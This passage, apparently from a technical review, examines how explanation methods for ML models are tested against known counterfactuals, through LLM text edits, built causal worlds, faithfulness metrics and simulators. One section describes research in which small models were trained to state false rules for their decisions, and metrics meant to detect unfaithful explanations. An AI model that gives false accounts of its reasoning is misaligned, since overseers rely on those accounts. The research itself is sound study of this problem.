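where "effect" is the causal concept effect in the population. A method that doubles every effect still passes, because it keeps the order. The requirement suits questions such as whether a hiring model gives more weight to gender than to experience, although it compares signed effects, so an effect of −3 ranks below an effect of +1.

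Their theorem has two parts. The first is that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The word "approximate" has a special meaning here. A text x̃ counts as an approximate counterfactual only if

f(x̃) = f(x*) + ε, with E[ε] = 0,

where x* is the true counterfactual text and ε is the error in the model's output. In other words, the errors have to average out to zero. The proof is then short. The average output for the approximate texts equals the average output for the true ones, so the method's expected score is the causal concept effect itself, and its order must be right.

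The second part concerns methods that use only recorded texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the concept in question. For any process that produces texts, a small modification can make such a method rank two changes wrongly. The proof adds a hidden factor H. Suppose that improving the food raises a model's rating by 2 stars and improving the service raises it by 1.5. Suppose also that H has happened to be 0 in exactly those cases where the food was bad. Now take a second model that gives the same ratings, except that it adds 1 star when the food is bad and subtracts 1 star when H is 0. In every recorded case, both adjustments apply or neither does, so the records of the two models are identical. But if somebody improves the food and leaves H at 0, only the subtraction remains, and the effect of food on the second model is 1 star, less than the effect of service. A method that sees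 the same records for both models has to give both the same ranking, so it is wrong about one of them. (The paper prints the adjustments with the opposite signs, which would raise the effect to 3 stars instead of reversing the order. Swapping them repairs the proof.)

The second model has to respond to H even when the text is the same, which a classifier that reads only the text can't do. Gat and colleagues suggest that in practice H might alter the text on its way to the model. Matching could fail in the same situation, since it also relies on recorded texts and their outputs. The theorem therefore shows only that a method is order-faithful if its errors average out to zero. It doesn't establish whether the errors of their two methods, ChatGPT and matching, average out to zero.

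If the errors don't average out, the guarantee fails even with unlimited data. In CEBaB, the effects of service and ambiance on BERT are 1.42 and 1.27. Edits that understate the first by 0.1 and overstate the second by 0.1 would give 1.32 and 1.37, reversing their order. Collecting more reviews or averaging ten edits of each review would make both estimates more precise, but they would still be wrong. Even when the errors do average out, the theorem covers only effects in a population. An explanation of one applicant's rejection has a single error, ε, of unknown size.

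### Unintended changes

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) examined a case in which the errors do not average out. They studied reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers in training. To measure how a reward model responds to a property of a text, they asked GPT-4o to rewrite the text with the opposite property and change nothing else. But GPT-4o almost always corrects typos, even when nobody asks it to.

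To show the consequences, they chose a property that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews got a score of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the typos caused the difference. Over the whole dataset, this false effect grew with the share of words that contained typos. Ten rewrites of each review wouldn't have helped, since nearly all of them would have corrected the typos.

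To correct for this, the researchers rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o turns the rewritten review back into one that starts with a vowel, and the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other. Both are free of typos and score −5.6, so the estimated effect is 0. On the whole dataset, the estimate stayed close to zero no matter how many typos they had added.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives the right effect on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the property. The first assumption would fail if GPT-4o corrected typos when making a review positive but left them in when making it negative. Rewriting twice doesn't make the counterfactual text itself better. In another example, GPT-4o made a review start with a vowel by changing "My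 girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite began with "My ex-girlfriend". The comparison is fair because both versions mistakenly add "ex-", but neither is the original review with only its first letter changed. They concede that there is no ground truth for the quality of the rewrites and that judging it is subjective.

*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) also acknowledges that a prompt meant to change one aspect of a text may change others, and recommends having people check the edits.

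### Edits that miss their target

In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), five language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edited texts to change their correct label, for example by turning a positive film review into a negative one. Each model used two prompting methods. To check the edits, ninety participants chose the label that best fitted each edited text, without relying on any model's classification.

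For film reviews, the edits succeeded between 42% and 73% of the time, depending on the model and the method. The range was 62% to 87% for news articles that had to change topic, and every edit succeeded for pairs of sentences whose logical relationship had to change. These percentages are uncertain because each is based on only 45 texts and agreement among participants was moderate (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The task also differs from CEBaB's because it requires changing a text's overall label instead of one concept. Still, the results show that a fluent edit may not make the requested change. If a third of the edits leave the concept unchanged, the estimated average effect will usually be too small.

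Using another model to check the edits is unreliable. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models as judges, and even the best kind of judge differed from the participants by an average of 23 percentage points. Models from a different family than the editor, with no training on the task, agreed with people most often. Judges trained on the dataset were better at labeling ordinary texts but worse at recognizing successful edits.

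### Missing downstream changes

An edit can also change its target correctly but leave out the effects of that change. In an example from Gat and colleagues, a patient describes a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste to an online doctor, who uses a model to suggest diagnoses. A bad cough can cause a sore throat in their causal diagram, so they asked GPT-4 to make the cough weaker, keep the loss of taste, and consider the cough's possible effect on the throat. In one version, the patient had only a slight soreness. In another, the patient had a mild cough and still found swallowing a bit painful, "though not severely so".

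They describe the second version as one in which GPT-4 ignored a possible change, but either version could be right. Whether this patient's throat would have hurt with a milder cough depends on whether the cough or an infection caused the soreness, and we can't tell which from the message. Answering this requires abduction, but GPT-4 skipped that step and wrote something plausible. Gat and colleagues recommend generating several versions and averaging, but acknowledge that GPT-4 may not mention sore throats as often as they really accompany milder coughs. They suggest weighting the versions by the true rate, which would require medical data. Even then, the result would be an average over similar patients.

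People who edit texts by hand face the same problem. CEBaB avoided it by telling its workers to change one concept and leave the others alone, so they did not have to decide whether a bad meal would also have lowered a diner's opinion of the waiter.

### Shared biases

For concepts such as gender and age, the editor's ideas about people affect the measurement. Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark from tweets on political topics. GPT-4 produced the reference texts by rewriting tweets to sound as if someone of a different age, gender or job had written them. When asked for a teenage girl's version of a tweet about feminism, it began with "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". When then asked to make the writer a farmer, it mentioned "ma" and being "out in the fields". A model's response to these texts shows how it treats a caricature of a teenage girl or a farmer, which may be different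 from how it treats tweets that real teenagers and farmers write.

The problem could be worse when the editing model and the explained model learned from similar texts. If both associate women with the same stereotyped phrases, the edits will contain the phrases the explained model reacts to, and the estimated effect of gender will be larger than the effect in real letters. If the explained model instead penalizes something the editing model doesn't associate with gender, such as a career break, the edits won't change it and the estimate will be too small.

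Similar biases can also make a method look more accurate than it is. On the tweets, ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for learned matching. But GPT-4 wrote the reference texts, and both models come from OpenAI, so the low error may partly reflect shared writing habits. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that the references came from a model.

Wang and colleagues' results offer some evidence about related models, though the models in their study judged edits and did not have their own decisions explained. With one prompting method, Llama 3 70B counted about 86% of its own edits to film reviews as successful, whereas people accepted 42%. (The paper describes these differences with the opposite sign, but that would put some success rates above 100%.) Microsoft's Phi-4, which belongs to a different family, accepted about 85% of Llama's edits, so the gap doesn't seem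 to come only from a model approving its own mistakes. Using an unrelated model as the judge therefore doesn't remove errors that language models have in common.

Evidence from texts with known causal rules suggests that ChatGPT succeeds on CEBaB partly because its edits resemble human ones. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) call human-written references an imperfect proxy and report the opposite ranking on texts with known causal rules. Edits by language models had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. The edits correctly ordered the effects of two concept changes on the same text 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, while matching did so 74% of the time.

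## Test worlds whose causal rules are known

Researchers can compute a true counterfactual if they wrote the rules that produced the data, as Bareinboim and colleagues did for their imaginary patients. They can build a small world from equations, draw cases from it, calculate what would have happened in each case if one fact had been different, and score explanations against the result. Toker and colleagues did this with whole texts.

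### How LIBERTy makes a counterfactual text

In LIBERTy, the framework that Toker and colleagues built, every concept is a number. In the world of job applications, gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, age runs from 0 to 2, race from 0 to 3, and education from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Two of the equations are

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise

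where each result is rounded to the nearest permitted whole number. The noise terms are the background factors. To make a pair of texts, the researchers

1. draw gender, race, age and all the noise at random, and compute the other concepts;
2. draw a template, which is the outline of a real personal statement, and a persona, which is a few facts such as why the applicant chose this career;
3. have GPT-4o write a statement from the concepts, the template and the persona;
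4. change one concept, keep the noise, and recompute every concept that depends on it;
5. have GPT-4o write a new statement from the new concepts and the same template and persona.

The difference between the explained model's outputs for the two statements is the effect that an explanation should report.

Suppose a woman has an age code of 1 and a race code of 2, and the noise in her education equation is 0.2. Her education is 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 = 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she were a man, it would be 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 = 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. If the noise in the experience equation is 0.5, experience would also rise from 1.3 to 1.6, or from 6–10 years of work to 11–25. The new statement describes a man with a higher degree and a longer career, whereas someone following CEBaB's instructions would have changed only the gender.

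Another woman with the same codes might have noise of −0.3. She also has a bachelor's degree (0.9 rounds to 1), but she would still have had one as a man (1.3 rounds to 1). The two women's statements need not reveal this difference, because GPT-4o is never given the noise. Toker and colleagues can compute both counterfactuals because they recorded the noise and can look it up for the abduction step. An explanation method has only the text, so it would get some individual effects wrong even if it used the correct equations. Part of the gap between the best method and a perfect score, which Toker and colleagues describe as room for improvement, therefore cannot be closed.

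GPT-4o writes at temperature zero because random token choices would add an unrecorded background factor. With random choices, changing one concept often produced an entirely new story. Temperature zero makes each pair reproducible, but GPT-4o can still change details that no equation covers. In one pair, a male nurse in psychiatric care becomes a woman in intensive care, as the equation for department requires. But the man trained as a registered nurse before finding his calling as a practical nurse, while the woman trained as a practical nurse to get into the field quickly. Because GPT-4o is part of the process that produces the texts, this difference counts as part of the effect of gender, even if it only reflects how GPT-4o tends to write.

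Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" because the world they built and its texts are artificial. Within that world, the counterfactuals are exact, or "gold", because they follow from Pearl's three steps. Thirteen people checked a sample and found 94% of the concept values in the texts, though only 85% in the job applications. They rated the counterfactual texts 4.4 out of 5 on whether the same person could have written them in a parallel world. These ratings show that the texts are believable, but they don't test whether real applicants' lives follow the equations.

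### Eight explanation methods on three datasets

LIBERTy has a dataset for each of three tasks, with 3,247 pairs of texts in all:

- predicting from an interview whether a nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work;
- diagnosing migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a forum post;
- rating a job applicant from a personal statement.

The nurses' causal diagram comes from a study in Minnesota, and statistical patterns inspired the other two diagrams. In the medical world, the disease causes the symptoms, so removing a symptom doesn't change the disease. It may change the model's diagnosis, though, and only the diagnosis matters for scoring an explanation.

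Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on texts from each world, and prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without training them on these texts. The table shows the average results for methods that explain single predictions. Error distance is the same average of three distances that Gat and colleagues used. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which a method gets the order right, so guessing would score about 0.5.

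| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with DeBERTa before training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Removing the concept from the network (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

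The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, only ranks concepts for a whole dataset, and it got between 33% and 45% of the comparisons right.

The best method compares texts using a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same label as the explained model. Its error was 0.16 when the explained model was also a trained DeBERTa, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, only slightly below the 0.52 of the next-best method. On job applications, Gemini's edits had the lowest error for GPT-4o (0.43). The DeBERTa-based method also missed race there, listing education, experience and age as the top three concepts, although race was among the three with the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings.

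Toker and colleagues conclude that Gemini's edits did badly because they don't follow the mechanism behind the data. This is probably right, but the comparison favors matching. The matching methods choose from 500 texts generated by the same equations as the test. Gemini sees none of these texts and has to guess how a change of gender affects education in an invented world. Its knowledge of real applicants might help with real statements but is of little use here. The choice of prompt also made Gemini's result slightly worse. The researchers describe their prompt as the best of four, but in their own results, one that simply lists all the concepts has a lower error (0.54 rather than 0.57). Both errors are much higher than that of the best matching method.

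### Sensitivity to gender, race and age

Toker and colleagues use the same pairs of texts to measure how much a concept changes each model's predictions. They add up the absolute changes in the model's class probabilities and compare the total with the true effect in the equations. On job applications, GPT-4o's total was 0.21 for gender (true effect 0.37), 0.42 for race (0.64) and 0.36 for age (0.91). Toker and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against bias made GPT-4o less sensitive to these concepts.

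The evidence for that explanation is mixed. GPT-4o reacted about as weakly to professional certificates (0.23) as to gender, and on the nurse interviews it reacted more strongly to race than any other model (0.72, with a true effect of 0.48). Llama's reactions to the interview concepts all fell between 0.21 and 0.23, which looks more like low sensitivity overall than caution about demographics. Neither model had learned from this world's data, so there is no reason to expect either to reproduce its effects. The paper's abstract refers to proprietary models in the plural, but GPT-4o was the only one tested.

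A low total also doesn't show that a model is unaffected by gender itself. Changing gender in this world can change education and experience too, so the total combines the model's response to the word "woman" with its response to those changes.

### Models with a known reason for their answers

LIBERTy's designers know how the texts are generated but not how the explained models reach their decisions. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead control the reason for a model's answer. They do this to test faithfulness metrics, which are scores meant to show whether a written explanation reports a model's real reasons.

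They edit a language model's knowledge in two ways. For example, one version believes that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. A good metric, applied to the version that believes she is a researcher, should give this explanation a higher score than "Rihanna is a lawyer". *Causal diagnosticity* is the share of pairs for which it does:

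D = share of pairs with score(faithful) > score(unfaithful).

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks. Four of the metrics alter the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and measure how much the answer's probability changes. Cutting the reasoning short, replacing it with dots or adding mistakes should matter if the model relied on it, while rewording it should not. A fifth metric, CC-SHAP, checks whether the same words of the input matter for the answer and for the explanation. Here are the results for these five on two tasks:

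| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Add mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reword it | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

No metric beat chance (0.5) by a statistically significant margin in every measurement. Rewording did best, with five of eight, but its highest score was only 0.61. On the hardest task, which requires several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance.

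The other two metrics scored only between 0 and 0.08, mostly because of ties. Both give only a few possible scores, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. One of them inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Neither explanation about Rihanna would mention a random word, so the two get the same score. The metric therefore can't distinguish them, but this doesn't show that it gives higher scores to unfaithful explanations.

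These tests depend on the edits working. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other one. It nearly always did for the questions about facts, but less than half the time for a task about analogies between cities and countries. CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 for Gemma on the analogies is therefore hard to interpret. The questions about facts have another advantage, because a model that would normally call Rihanna a singer has to change its answer. In the counting task, a model might learn that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, so the number of fruits on a list stays at two and the answer doesn't show whether the model used what it learned.

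For the main results, the researchers edited the models by adding the new facts to the prompt. When they changed Qwen's weights instead, the score for replacing the reasoning with dots fell from 0.82 to 0.46 on the questions about facts. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on this task, but that correlation depends on the two metrics that score near zero with both methods. The ranking of the other metrics changes a good deal.

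In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of the small model Gemma 2 2B, each to make decisions using a randomly chosen rule about one to four of the ten fields in a record. Some versions also learned to state their true rule, others learned to state a false rule about different fields, and the rest got no training in giving reasons. Another language model then saw ten of a version's decisions and had to predict that version's decisions on other records.

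When a version's explanation matched its true rule, the explanation was at least as useful as any tool for looking inside the network. When the explanation was false or missing, methods that measure how strongly the output responds to each field improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several better-known tools, including sparse autoencoders (which split activations into features that people can label) and circuit tracing, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly detected which fields and values were in the record, rather than which ones decided the outcome.

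### Nearest-input search against known equations

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, Smith (2023) tested DiCE, a program that searches for changes to a record that flip a classifier's prediction. Smith invented three datasets about students, trained a classifier on each to predict whether an outcome would be above average, and had DiCE find 30 changed records. Smith then inferred each student's background factors, put the changed values into the true equations, and calculated the outcome. In 10 of the 30 cases, the calculated outcome contradicted the classifier's prediction.

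A third of DiCE's explanations were wrong. In nine of these ten conflicts, the cause was a difference between the classifier's rule and the world's rule, rather than DiCE ignoring how one feature affects another, because DiCE had changed only features that affect no other feature relevant to the outcome. In the dataset with the most conflicts (5 of 10), the classifier used a grade that had no effect on the outcome, and every conflict involved a change to this grade. Like the advice to get a landline, these explanations were right about how the prediction would change but wrong about how the outcome would change.

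The remaining conflict did arise because one feature affected another. DiCE lowered one grade and raised another, which raised a third. The outcome was then 79.08, just above the average of 79.07. Without the change to the third grade, it would have been about 78.6, as DiCE's explanation implied.

Smith did the calculations by hand and calls the results inconclusive. The count of conflicts may be too low. Two other explanations in the table change only a feature that has no effect on the outcome, yet the table lists a much higher outcome for both. Unless the table omits another change, they should count as conflicts too.

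### Replaying one episode in a simulator

A simulator can show a true counterfactual by running the same episode again. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, did this with CARLA, a driving simulator. They wanted to test claims that world models can show what would have happened if a car had driven differently. In a typical episode, a car approaches an intersection and another vehicle pulls out of a side street. The researchers recorded three runs of each episode:

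- the car drives as planned and the other vehicle pulls out;
- the car accelerates, brakes or stops instead, and the other vehicle still pulls out;
- the car makes the same change, but the other vehicle never pulls out.

The second run is the true counterfactual. The usual way to predict it is to give a world model the car's new path and the video from before the other vehicle appears. The model can then produce a realistic video without the other vehicle, because nothing in its input shows that the vehicle was coming. This method answers the second-level question of what tends to happen after such an action, and it leaves out abduction.

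To score a prediction, Zhang and colleagues measured how much more it resembled the true counterfactual than the run without the event. If this difference is Δ, and d is the difference for the true counterfactual itself, the score is

(Δ + d) / (2d),

which is 1 for the true counterfactual and 0 for the run without the event. Over 186 cases, two world models scored 0.38 and 0.31.

The researchers then added what the camera had recorded. Their method estimates where everything in the video was, works out how the scene would have looked from the car's new position, and uses the same world model to fill in the gaps. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 without retraining. This is good evidence that the missing abduction step caused much of the error.

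Even when the true counterfactual is available, the choice of score matters. When the researchers used the simplified method with footage from a different episode with a similar event, the two models scored 0.62 and 0.64, close to their scores of 0.66 and 0.67 with the right footage. The score mainly measured whether some vehicle pulled out. A second measure, which compares the images region by region, showed the mistake. Its error was 0.56 for both models with the wrong footage, compared with 0.23 and 0.26 with the right footage.

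The predictions cover only one second, and the other vehicles follow a script. Over a longer period, a pedestrian might stop because the car slowed down, but the method would show the pedestrian walking on as in the recording.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a system that a language model controls. Across 100 test cases, its counterfactual method tracked the true alternative outcomes more closely than two other methods, although one of them had access to the real system.

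### From built worlds to real data

The main objection to all these tests is that a method that succeeds in a test world may fail on a real process whose causal rules are unknown. In the loan example, a method that uses the 0.3 equation for savings would score perfectly in a test world built with that equation, but its advice would fail if the 0.1 equation holds for the real applicant.

Toker and colleagues reply that their equations don't have to match reality, because a faithful explanation describes the model being explained. This is partly convincing, since the model did give different outputs for the two texts, however the texts were produced. But the equations determine the second text, and so which effect counts as correct. The ranking of methods also depends on the test, as the opposite results for CEBaB and LIBERTy show.

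Researchers who estimate treatment effects have studied this problem on a larger scale. They often use semi-simulated data, in which people's characteristics are real but a formula produces their outcomes with and without treatment. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared 19 methods on 112 such datasets and 5 real ones, and found that rankings on the semi-simulated data did not carry over to the real data. In one comparison, the methods ranked somewhat differently on two datasets that had the same nearly 14 million records and the same treatments, and differed only in whether the outcomes were simulated.

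The simulated rankings may still be right, because real data lack the true individual effects. Panagopoulos had to use other measures there, such as the observed benefit among the 20% of people a method would treat first. Even within the semi-simulated data, these measures disagreed with the true effects, and the method with the smallest error in individual effects ranked 13th on average by the observed benefit in that 20%. Explanation methods also solve a different problem from treatment-effect methods, so these results are a reason for caution but don't test explanation methods directly.

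Making a test world more realistic does not guarantee that its counterfactuals are correct. *ProCause* (2025) describes two options. Researchers can write the process by hand, which gives exact counterfactuals but may be unrealistic, or fit a generative model to real data and treat its counterfactuals as the truth. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that a fitted model can reproduce the data well and still have the wrong counterfactuals. *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* (2025) tested one such generator and found that the method that looked best with one random seed could be among the worst with another. The paper still argues for more synthetic experiments, with better designs.

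One improvement is to test methods on many worlds. *CausalProfiler* (2025) draws causal models at random from a class that the researcher defines and computes the true answers for each, so a method can't succeed just because it suits one set of equations. Another improvement is to use a physical system. For *The Causal Chambers* (2024), Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two computer-controlled devices in which researchers can set and measure many variables, and checked a causal model of each device by experiment. The devices produce real data, and their causal rules are much better established than any equation for savings. But nobody can repeat the same moment in a physical device with all the background factors unchanged, so individual counterfactuals still depend on the model.

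A tool's failure in a built world may be more informative than its success. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that struggles with simple, known rules is unlikely to handle the harder task of auditing a real model. The argument works if the built world is easier than the real one in every way that matters to the tool. That isn't guaranteed even in their own test, which used ready-made sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. These might work less well after training has added a new rule to the model. Gemini's edits in LIBERTy had a similar handicap, because Gemini had to guess the invented rules.

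The argument is stronger when a method fails across a range of worlds that includes the plausible ones. In the loan example, the nearest-input search that changes only income always returns 50, which is the lowest sufficient income only if income has no effect on savings. A bank that is sure income affects savings can therefore reject 50 as the lowest income that would have got this applicant the loan, even if it doesn't know the size or direction of the effect.
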